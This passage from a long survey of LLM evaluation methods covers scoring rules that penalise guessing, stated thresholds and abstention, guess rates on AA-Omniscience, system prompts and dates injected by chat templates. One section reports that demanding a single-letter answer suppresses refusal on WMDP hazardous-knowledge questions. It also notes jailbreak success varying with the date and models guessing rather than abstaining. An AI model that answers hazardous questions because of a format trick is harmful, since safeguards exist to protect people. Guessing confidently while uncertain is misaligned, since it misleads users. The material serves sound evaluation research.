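| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

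The first two columns score the same answers in two ways, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers, which was 28% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47% for Grok 4. Telling the models that a wrong answer would lose one point improved every model's score under that rule, with gains ranging from 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 20 for Grok 4. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. It had abstained on about a third of the questions when given no scoring rule, so its ordinary accuracy understated what it could get right.

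With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

When the prompt stated no scoring rule, the consistency check reduced errors but also cut accuracy by 3 to 13 points, giving a developer who cared only about accuracy a reason to reject it. When the prompt stated a rule, the check improved the score at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues present this as evidence that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt such techniques. The no-penalty result is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers changed the technique for that condition. When the model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of abstaining.

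Stating the rule also makes a test less like ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, and they count realism as an advantage of closed rubrics. An open-rubric score shows whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, but measuring its default caution requires a separate run without the rule.

### Whether open models follow a stated threshold

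A model can also abstain more under a stated rule without responding to the rule's threshold. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon gave 1,000 short factual questions to versions from three stages of post-training in each family, 12 in all.

On 500 of the questions, Moon used Kalai and colleagues' rule at several thresholds and added a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained. Qwen3-14B is one of several other models Moon tested for comparison.

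| Models and prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| The same, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| The same, with the extra line | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| The same, with the extra line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

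A model that followed the rule would usually abstain more at a higher threshold, and never less. Without the extra line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 5.5 points. With the line, abstention was so high at every threshold that it had little room to rise. Abstention had more room to rise for Qwen3-14B, but it still changed by only about three points.

The models' choices on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a stricter one, unless its confidence has changed. On average, models broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions when the prompt contained only the rule, and for one version the figure was 40.1%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence, and that random variation could add some reversals.

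Paraphrasing the rule had a larger effect than changing the threshold. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the average abstention rate was 20% with the original wording and 24% when Moon expressed the rule as a points penalty. Two other paraphrases produced rates of 35% and 10%, and a request for a short reply produced 9%. A line that permitted abstention without giving a threshold produced 55%.

Moon uses "threshold compliance" to mean answering exactly when the model's own probability of being right is above the stated threshold. This requires a permitted way to abstain, a usable estimate of the chance of being right, and a decision based on comparing that estimate with the threshold. The "I abstain" line supplies only the first. A tester who saw abstention rise from 20% to 91% might mistake a response to the mention of abstaining for caution about risk.

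Moon tested the comparison step separately by supplying the probability. The prompt showed the model its earlier answer, stated a chance between 20% and 95% that the answer was correct, and gave the scoring rule, so the model only had to decide whether to submit the answer. On a measure where 1 means switching exactly at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but this skill did not carry over to its decisions on ordinary questions.

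A harness can apply the confidence threshold t itself. Moon had each model estimate whether its answer was true, converted the estimate into a probability using labelled examples, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded t. This policy answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It clearly outscored the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but the advantage depended on having labelled examples similar to the test questions. When Moon used labels from one trivia dataset and tested on another, less familiar one, the policy did worse than the "I abstain" line at 0.75.

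Training only partly helped. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at others. The model answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although it should answer more at the lower threshold. At 0.75 it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to over 93%. Training on four thresholds put the answer rates in the right order, but asking for a short reply still removed the model's caution. These results come from one training recipe on a small model, so they are weak evidence that training cannot work. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on two thresholds did better than always abstaining at 0.75, a threshold it was not trained on.

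These results do not apply directly to the strongest models, which Moon did not test. The four commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. But other evidence also suggests models respond unevenly to stated stakes. Raising the penalty had almost no effect on the models in Kim and Jung's test, and Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

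### Rules that the model never sees

A scoring rule that the prompt does not state can change the scores and the ranking of models in that run, but not their answers. Kalai and colleagues collected their closed-rubric answers, given without seeing the rule, once and rescored them at each penalty. A hidden rule can affect later answers only if someone uses the scores to train or select models.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) shows the effect on ranking in a test of three retrieval products. These products search a customer's documents and give what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers loaded the same 1,000 documents into each product and asked it 1,000 factual questions three times. They deducted four points for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, but did not tell the products about the penalty.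 The documents did not contain the answer to 18 questions, and the researchers deducted four points for any answer to these, even a correct one.

| Product | Accuracy | Abstained | Answered when the documents lacked the answer | Score with penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

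Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's product led once wrong answers carried a penalty. The three products were almost equally reliable when they answered, at 97% to 98%, so they differed mainly in when they declined. Although they did not test it, do Rosario and colleagues suggest that a product that always answers could do more harm on private documents, where a model's general knowledge would be much less likely to fill a gap correctly.

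OpenAI's product led at every penalty they tried, from one point to nine. Its lead at the one-point penalty depends on the special treatment of the 18 questions. The published rates imply that Gemini would have led at that penalty, by about 0.94 to 0.93, if correct answers to those questions had earned their normal point.

The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, although their product did not win. After the test, they found that OpenAI's and Google's products had received an instruction explaining how to decline, while their own had not. Only CustomGPT.ai's abstention rate therefore reflects behaviour without that prompting, and the other two products might have declined even less often without it.

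Kalai and colleagues argue more broadly that developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores, so right-or-wrong grading leads to models that guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) similarly argues that unpenalised errors encourage both models and the laboratories training them to attempt every question.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. The proof shows that guessing maximises the score, the survey shows that influential benchmarks use such scores, and the consistency-check experiment shows that a useful safeguard can lower accuracy. None of them shows that a developer rejected a safeguard because it lowered accuracy, or how much less a model would guess if its developer had used another metric. Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduced abstention fits the argument, but their comparison did not isolate the effect of the scoring rule.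 A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for errors, then compare them on prompts that don't state a scoring rule.

Researchers have directly tested the effect of stating a scoring rule by changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its high starting rate also shows that a developer can produce a model that often abstains even while most leading benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

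### Guess rates in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions, to penalise guessing. Its headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer loses one point and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is similar to the guess rate defined earlier except that its denominator includes partly correct answers.

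*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) prints the prompt used for the original version. It names the topic and tells the model to "answer with JUST the answer (no explanation)". It also tells the model to say so if it does not know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt thus recommends abstaining over answering wrongly, but it does not state a confidence threshold or the penalty for an error.

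The grading also allows the model to express doubt. In one example from the grader's instructions, the model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then names two possible people, one of them correct. The grader counts this reply as not attempted.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, removing questions that had become too easy. The table shows the guess rates of four leading models. The two Gemini figures come from the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the Claude figure from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the GPT figure from its November article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

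| Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

The guess rate covers only questions that the model failed to get right, so Astra's 59% does not mean that most of its answers were false. Readers can estimate the shares of right and wrong answers for Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon from their guess rates and their headline scores of 48 and 54. If c is the share of right answers and h is the guess rate, the headline score divided by 100 is c − h(1 − c).

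| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than the other model, but it also gives almost four times as many wrong answers. It scores higher on accuracy, slightly lower with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, and much lower with a three-point penalty. The scores in the last column are based on the same answers, and either model might have answered differently if the prompt had stated the larger penalty.

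Guess rates have also changed quickly. In November 2025, according to The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro had a guess rate of 88% on the original test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without losing accuracy. The questions changed in October, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

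Some of the incentives have changed too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the company's main index and gives 5% to avoiding guesses, measured as one minus the guess rate. Attempting one more doubtful question raises a model's index score on average only if its chance of being right is above

1 / (2(1 − c) + 1 − h)

The threshold is about 58% for a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results and 84% for one with Opus 5.5's. A developer who wants to rank high on this index therefore has a reason to discourage guesses that are unlikely to be right on these questions. Another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives credit only for right answers, so guessing can still raise a model's score there.

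AA-Omniscience does not measure how often a chat product invents facts. Its questions are so hard that only an expert would be likely to know the answers, and the models cannot search the web, though many products can. If version 1.1 uses the published prompt, the models are also told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Users seldom include that advice in their questions, and a model with a low guess rate on the test may guess more often without it.

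## Why demanding a letter suppresses refusal

An instruction to output only a letter can also stop a model from refusing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models the same questions on hazardous subjects, with and without answer options. The models refused some questions in free text but almost never refused them as multiple choice. The researchers then looked inside the models for an explanation, and tested whether the options or the accompanying instruction caused the change.

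### The same questions with and without options

The questions came from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. For the free-text version, the researchers removed the options and reworded 830 questions that referred to them, for example changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In the multiple-choice version, the system prompt described the model as an exam assistant and told it to "output only the letter of the correct answer". They looked at the most probable next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. In the free-text version, the system prompt asked for an accurate answer. They sampled ten replies per question from Llama and eight from Qwen, then searched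 them for phrases such as "I cannot".

Llama refused in 3,713 of its 36,680 free-text replies (10.1%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). In multiple choice, refusals were close to zero, even on questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten free-text replies.

In multiple choice, Llama also answered the questions it usually refused in free text about as accurately as the ones it never refused, and slightly more accurately in some subject areas. Its refusals therefore didn't mean it lacked the knowledge. The evidence from Qwen is thinner because it refused only 67 questions. It answered 40 of those correctly in multiple choice.

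### Separating the options from the instruction

The multiple-choice prompt differed from the free-text one in several ways, so the researchers built it up in steps. They used 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in free text and answered correctly in multiple choice. Every version contained the question, the four options and the cue "Answer:". Some added a role sentence, such as "Choose the one correct option." Others added both a role sentence and a format instruction, such as "Respond with only the corresponding letter".

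Instead of collecting whole replies, the researchers measured the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I", the usual first word of its refusals.

| Prompt | Probability of a refusal-opening word |
|---|---|
| Question, options and "Answer:" | About 0.5 |
| The same, with a role sentence | 0.34–0.52 |
| The same, with a role sentence and the letter instruction | About 0.05 |

With the letter instruction, the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction gave the same result, and moving it between the system prompt and the user's message made no measurable difference. Qwen also committed to a letter only when the prompt demanded one.

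Most of the drop in refusal therefore comes from the answer-forcing instruction. The options may still have had some effect. Llama had refused each of these questions in at least 60% of its free-text replies, so the probability of a refusal was probably above 0.5 before the options were added. But the free-text runs used a different system prompt, so the effect of the options is hard to estimate. The researchers did not test a strict format, such as an order to reply with one word, on questions without options, so it is unclear whether other answer-forcing instructions have the same effect.

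The first word is a good sign of refusal in Llama's free-text replies. "I" opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. Because the other replies were far more numerous, about 87% of all replies that began with "I" were refusals. For Qwen, the researchers counted both "I" and "As" (from "As a language model"), and about 60% of replies that began with either word were refusals. They did not run this check on multiple-choice prompts, where "I" might begin an answer such as "I think it's B".

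A one-word measure would also work poorly on many newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) points out that Qwen 3, with reasoning on, starts with "Okay" whether or not it then refuses.

Common harnesses use instructions like those in the experiment. The *WMDP* test in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect harness, uses Inspect's stock multiple-choice instruction. That instruction is almost the same as one of the three wordings that suppressed refusal in Llama. lm-eval has no such instruction in its default layout, but its scoring method would not record Llama's refusals.

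### Tracking the next word layer by layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer to see which word the model is provisionally predicting at that point. These readings are often poor because different layers can represent the same information differently. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) improves the readings by training a correction for each layer, so that the layer's reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

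Epifantsev and colleagues used this tuned lens to compare the two formats. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The probability of the refusal-opening word stayed near zero throughout, even for questions the models had refused in free text. In free text, the probability of that word rose gradually from about layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen, and it rose further for questions the models refused more often.

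Models normally choose a letter in the middle layers when answering multiple-choice questions, even harmless ones. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found this in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* using tasks that included one that states that corn is yellow and asks for the letter next to the right colour. They ran the same question with the correct answer in different positions and copied activations from one run into another. Replacing the activation at one of a few middle layers could change the model's choice of letter, and later layers then made that letter more probable.

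Epifantsev and colleagues trained separate corrections for the two kinds of prompt, which weakens the comparison between formats. They trained the multiple-choice corrections on prompts where the model's final prediction was almost always a letter. That training could have pushed the readings from earlier layers towards letters and away from refusals.

### Similarity to a refusal direction

The tuned lens tracks particular words. To look for refusal more generally, the researchers compared each activation with a "refusal direction". They calculated this direction from prompts in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset:

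refusal direction = average activation on refused prompts − average activation on answered prompts

They then measured the cosine similarity between the activation for each WMDP question and that direction. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The table gives approximate values for Llama at layer 11, where the refusal signal was strongest.

| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction |
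|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, for reference | 0.34 |
| Mostly refused WMDP questions, free text | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Benign prompts, for reference | 0.03 |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a threefold difference between formats. The difference is larger when measured from the benign prompts as a baseline. The questions were a little over a quarter of the way from the benign value to the harmful one in free text, but only about 2% of the way in multiple choice. Qwen differed in the same direction, but its values were all near zero and the researchers treat them as only suggestive.

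Another test supports the idea that the direction reflects refusal rather than the answer itself. Removing it from Llama's activations made refusal less likely in free text but barely changed the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions.

But a single direction doesn't capture every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or tend to decline. Some prompts were harmful, while others were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. The similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, models still declined about 30–50% of the prompts in the sets unrelated to safety.

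Low similarity to one refusal direction therefore does not rule out other kinds of refusal activity, and it provides little information about abstention. Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that a fast route to a letter may also explain why models pick an option when all the options are wrong, but they did not test this.

### Switching off the heads that favour letters

The layer readings and similarity scores show that refusal signals are weaker when a model is choosing a letter, but not that choosing a letter weakens refusal. To test whether it does, the researchers examined Llama's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. They ranked the heads by how strongly each favoured the tokens A, B, C and D, then switched off the top ten.

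On questions that Llama had mostly refused in free text, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the word that opens a refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed little. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that selecting a letter competes with refusal.

The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making the letters less probable must make something else more probable. The refusal-opening word gained about a third of the probability that the correct letter lost. The random heads do not control for this, because switching them off left the letters almost as probable as before.

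The heads cannot explain why the similarity to the refusal direction was already low at layer 11. They are in layers 24 to 31, and later layers cannot change the activations of earlier ones while the model is processing a prompt. The heads may still help make a letter more likely than a refusal in the final output.

The effect did not appear in Qwen. The researchers report that it was also absent under the system prompt that demands a letter, the condition that most needs explaining. The evidence that the letter instruction sharply reduces refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence for the proposed mechanism.

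Both models have about eight billion parameters and the study used only one benchmark, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models or on other questions. Other work from 2026 has found that multiple-choice formats reduce refusal across many models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports that format also affects other safety scores, including those for bias and sycophancy.

### What a hazardous-knowledge score shows

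A high multiple-choice score on WMDP is evidence that a model knows the material, but it doesn't show whether the deployed model would refuse to share it. Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI does on some of its biology tests, would not help, because models told to answer with a letter almost never refuse.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) claims only that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A high score does not necessarily mean that a model is unsafe, since it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working plan.

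Li, Pan and colleagues also kept the most dangerous material out of WMDP by writing questions about knowledge related to the real hazards and removing sensitive and export-controlled information. Its questions are therefore not necessarily ones a model should refuse. Llama's 10% refusal rate in free text doesn't show how reliably it would decline a truly dangerous request, and some of those refusals may have been overcautious.

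Clues in the answer options can inflate WMDP scores, even when the scores are only meant to measure knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They built a stricter version by removing questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273. They also note that the benchmark tests factual knowledge and does not directly evaluate whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

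Some developers report knowledge and refusal separately. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives WMDP scores of 90.0% for biology, 85.3% for chemistry and 90.1% for cybersecurity, from tests without the safeguards used in the released product. In separate tests, Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology and chemistry requests. A model can therefore score highly on hazardous knowledge and still refuse every dangerous request in a test. These results don't measure the effect of format, because the requests were different from the WMDP questions.

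It is not always clear whether safeguards were on during a WMDP run. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that the model scored 90.9% on biology with safeguards active. The Grok 4.6 card repeats that score in a section on tests that ran without safeguards unless otherwise stated. If the safeguards were active, they could have blocked at most 9.1% of the questions.

The label on a score can also mislead readers. Inspect Evals lists WMDP under "Safeguards", although it scores the test by accuracy alone. LatticeFlow AI's *Harmful Knowledge*, a commercial test with similar questions, converts accuracy into a "safety score". The company says the test measures knowledge, not refusal, but a refusal counts as a wrong answer and so affects the score.

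LatticeFlow AI's safety score peaks at 1.0 when accuracy is 25%, the level expected from guessing, and falls to zero at accuracies of 0% and 100%. The company's published examples roughly fit a straight line on each side of the peak. On that basis, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right would score about 0.13. If the same model refused 72% of the questions at random, its accuracy would drop to about 25% and its safety score would rise to 1.0, which the company interprets as a lack of specialised hazardous knowledge. If it refused every question, it would score zero. The test's sample prompt tells the model to begin with a letter, which probably makes refusals rare, but a high score could still come from either a model that lacks the knowledge or one that often declines to share it.

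Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting multiple-choice safety scores alongside results from open-ended questions. But even an open-ended test of the model alone may miss part of what happens in a product. LatchBio analysed several deployed models and found that refusals on biology tasks came overwhelmingly from separate moderation systems, except for Grok 4.6, where nearly all came from the model itself. Epifantsev and colleagues tested models without moderation systems, so their results do not show whether a product's moderation system would block a request that the model would answer.

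A test of deployed refusal, like a test of abstention, needs cases where the system should decline and cases where it should not. LatchBio's BioSecBench-Refusal measures how often a system refuses disguised or hazardous biology tasks and how often it completes routine ones. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system tested to score above 50% on both measures.

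## System prompts, hidden dates and access routes

A test may have no system prompt, or it may use one from the model's developer, the harness or a product. Testers can't always see what the model received.

| Condition | Who writes the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | Nobody | lm-eval's default layout for lettered questions |
| Default template | The model's developer | A knowledge cutoff and today's date |
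| Harness prompt | The tester or the harness | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Product prompt | The company that runs the product | The instructions in Anthropic's Claude apps |

Leaving the system prompt blank doesn't guarantee the first condition, because the chat template that adds an open model's turn markers can also insert its own text. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, examined the templates of six open models and found that all six insert a knowledge cutoff and a date. In two of them, Granite and Mistral, the date is in a default system message that disappears when the tester supplies another. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." to either model therefore also removes the default message, including the date.

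Companies can also add text to the prompt on their own servers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt empty for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the model could still give the current date.

The right test conditions depend on whose experience the tester wants to predict. People who use a chat app get the product's system prompt. A company that builds software on the developer interface (API) usually writes its own system prompt, but may use none.

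### What a product's prompt adds

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its chat products in August 2024 (Willison, 2024). According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's web, desktop and mobile apps put such a prompt at the start of every conversation. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the developer API, so a test run through the API omits them unless the tester adds them.

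The table lists some instructions from published Claude prompts. The first comes from PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's System prompt updates* (2025), and the others come from daily.dev's summary of the changes Anthropic made in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. The last column gives the measurement that omitting each instruction could affect.

| Subject | Instruction | What a bare test could misjudge |
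|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Briefly remind users that answers about very obscure facts may be hallucinated | How often the product admits doubt |
| Missing details | Prefer acting to asking clarifying questions | How often the product asks back |
| Tone | Keep responses concise | How much explanation users get |
| Sensitive subjects | Follow added guidance on child safety and disordered eating | How the product handles risky requests |
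| Contested topics | Guard against users who demand a yes or no to take a screenshot of it | How often the product takes a side |

Some system prompt instructions fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Before April 2026, Anthropic's system prompt included a clarification about the Trump presidency, which Anthropic removed once a newer model's training data covered the subject. Testing an older model without the system prompt would have measured its knowledge without that clarification.

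Anthropic's published system prompt shows what the company asks of the model, but not how much the prompt changes the model's behaviour, since training may already have taught it to behave that way. Copying the prompt into a harness also reproduces only part of the product. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, which applies only to certain chats without web search. The prompts for all other chats are unpublished.

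### Requests for short answers

Many developers ask models for short answers to save money or fit a small screen. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this instruction makes models worse at resisting misinformation. The test questions were written in English, French and Spanish, and some were based on satirical articles. One asks which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a political party, wins the elections. A good reply says the plan is fictional.

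The researchers asked 17 models these questions under two groups of system prompts. The neutral group included "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and the concise group included "Answer the question briefly". Each group contained several wordings so that the result would not depend on one odd phrase. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged the replies by majority vote.

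Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be concise, and the largest drop was 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room for the explanation a model needs to reject a false claim. This is plausible, but the comparison does not test it. Moon's experiment on scoring rules had a similar result, as asking for a short reply cut abstention by about half in small open models.

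The 20% figure from *Phare* can't be applied directly to a current chat app, because the models tested are from 2025 or earlier and "answer in a few words" is a stronger demand than a line about conciseness in a long product prompt. Harnesses often require brevity too, as AA-Omniscience does with its instruction to give "JUST the answer". A test can therefore understate or overstate a product's resistance to false claims, depending on whether the test prompt or the product prompt calls for shorter answers.

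### Dates that change from day to day

Many chat templates insert the current date from the computer's clock into the system prompt, so the same test run on different days gives the model different prompts. Even when the date is irrelevant to the question, as in a school mathematics problem, it is part of the input the model uses to compute its answer.

Zahran and colleagues measured the effect on six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They used part of MMLU, GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval, and IFEval, which checks whether replies obey instructions about their form. For each model and test, they ran the same 96 items under nine plausible dates between 2024 and 2026. The models always chose the most probable next token, and repeating a run with the same date reproduced every output exactly, so any difference in results between dates was due to the change of date.

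Suppose that changing the date turns a right answers wrong and b wrong answers right, out of N items. Then

share of items that switch = (a + b) / N

change in accuracy = |a − b| / N

The median share of items that switched was 6.6%, and the highest was 23.7%. The median change in accuracy was only 2.3 points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of items, about as many as changing the batch size did.

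| Model | Items that switched between right and wrong | Final answers whose text changed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 15.9% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 9.5% | 81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.0% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 68% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5.9% | 69% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.7% | 38% |

One MMLU question asks for the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. With the date set to 10 February 2025, Llama-3.2-3B calculated that 1² + 1 = 2, treated this as nonzero, and answered that there were no zeros. When the date was set to 12 February, it correctly reduced the sum to 0.

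The switches seem to raise accuracy about as often as they lower it. If each were independent and equally likely to do either, the expected size of the change in accuracy would be about 0.8 × √(0.066 / 96), or 2.1 points, which is close to the 2.3 that the researchers measured. By the same formula, accuracy on a 1,000-item test would change by only about two-thirds of a point. The date therefore matters less for the overall score on a large benchmark than for a study of which questions a model gets wrong.

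Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report larger numbers because they ran nine open models under every date in 2024 and compared each model's best date with its worst. BLEU, in the last row, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

| Test | Average gap, best to worst date | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
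| MMLU (multiple choice) | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 3.8 points | 6.1 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| English to Czech translation | 1.9 BLEU | 2.8 BLEU |

Gaps were larger when models had to write out their work. The harness scored multiple-choice items using only the probability of the answer token, whereas a small early change can grow over the course of a long solution. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step on MMLU made its accuracy vary more with the date. Larger models were not protected either, since the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss had the largest gap on five of the six tests in the table.

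However, the best and worst of several hundred runs will always look far apart, and two dates usually differ by much less. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the standard deviation across dates was 0.78% of its average accuracy, which would be about half a point for a model that averages 60%. The tests were also small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its 7.3-point gap is 12 problems. Nearly all of the GSM8K gaps are multiples of 1/132, which suggests a sample of about 132 problems.

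No date raised accuracy for models in general. When a date raised one model's accuracy above its yearly average, it did the same for another model 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Changing the date by one day can still reverse a close ranking. Qwen3-Next led gpt-oss-120B on MMLU with the date set to 26 June 2024 but trailed it with the date set to 27 June.

The effect also appears in closed models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days in December 2025 with reasoning turned off, and its accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points. They ran every test twice each day and the two scores always matched, so random variation between runs is an unlikely cause.

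The date probably affects accuracy no more than other small changes to the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied by the same 0.78% across six wordings of the system instruction, and by 0.75% when the answer options were shuffled. Unlike the wording or the option order, the date changes without anyone deciding to change it.

### What harnesses do about the date

Zahran and colleagues read the code of 11 widely used evaluation stacks, including lm-eval, HELM and simple-evals, and found that none fixes the date by default. Five apply the model's chat template automatically, four do so only on request, and two leave it to the company that serves the model. Some of the 11 save the full prompt, usually as an option, but none records the date as a field in its results. The audit did not cover Inspect.

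Research papers seldom supply the missing information. The same researchers found 16 papers accepted at leading conferences that used a model whose template inserts the current date. None states the date, although 13 name the type of graphics processor.

A harness can also send an old date without anyone noticing. Hugging Face ran Llama-3.2-3B for its Open LLM Leaderboard on 27 September 2024, but the saved prompts contain the template's fallback date of 26 July. The measurements are consistent with one another, but a product that inserts the real date would have sent the model a different prompt.

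Both groups of researchers advise testers to fix the date and report it, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer removing it where the template allows. Fixing the date makes a run repeatable, but the result still depends on the date chosen. People use a deployed product on every day of the year, so testing under several dates would give a better estimate of what they experience.

Safety results can also depend on the date, particularly when testers have selected cases by their outcome. Zahran and colleagues took 786 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B with the date set to 26 April 2026. They tried eight other plausible dates, and between 15% and 32% of the jailbreaks failed on each. Only 2.5% failed on all eight. Some decline was likely because the set contained only successes, so any result that changed had to become a failure.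 The experiment does not show that the model was safer on other dates, since it left out prompts that had failed with the April date and might have worked with another.

In a test without this selection, which used 100 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, no plausible date significantly changed how often any of the six models refused.

### Dates chosen to do damage

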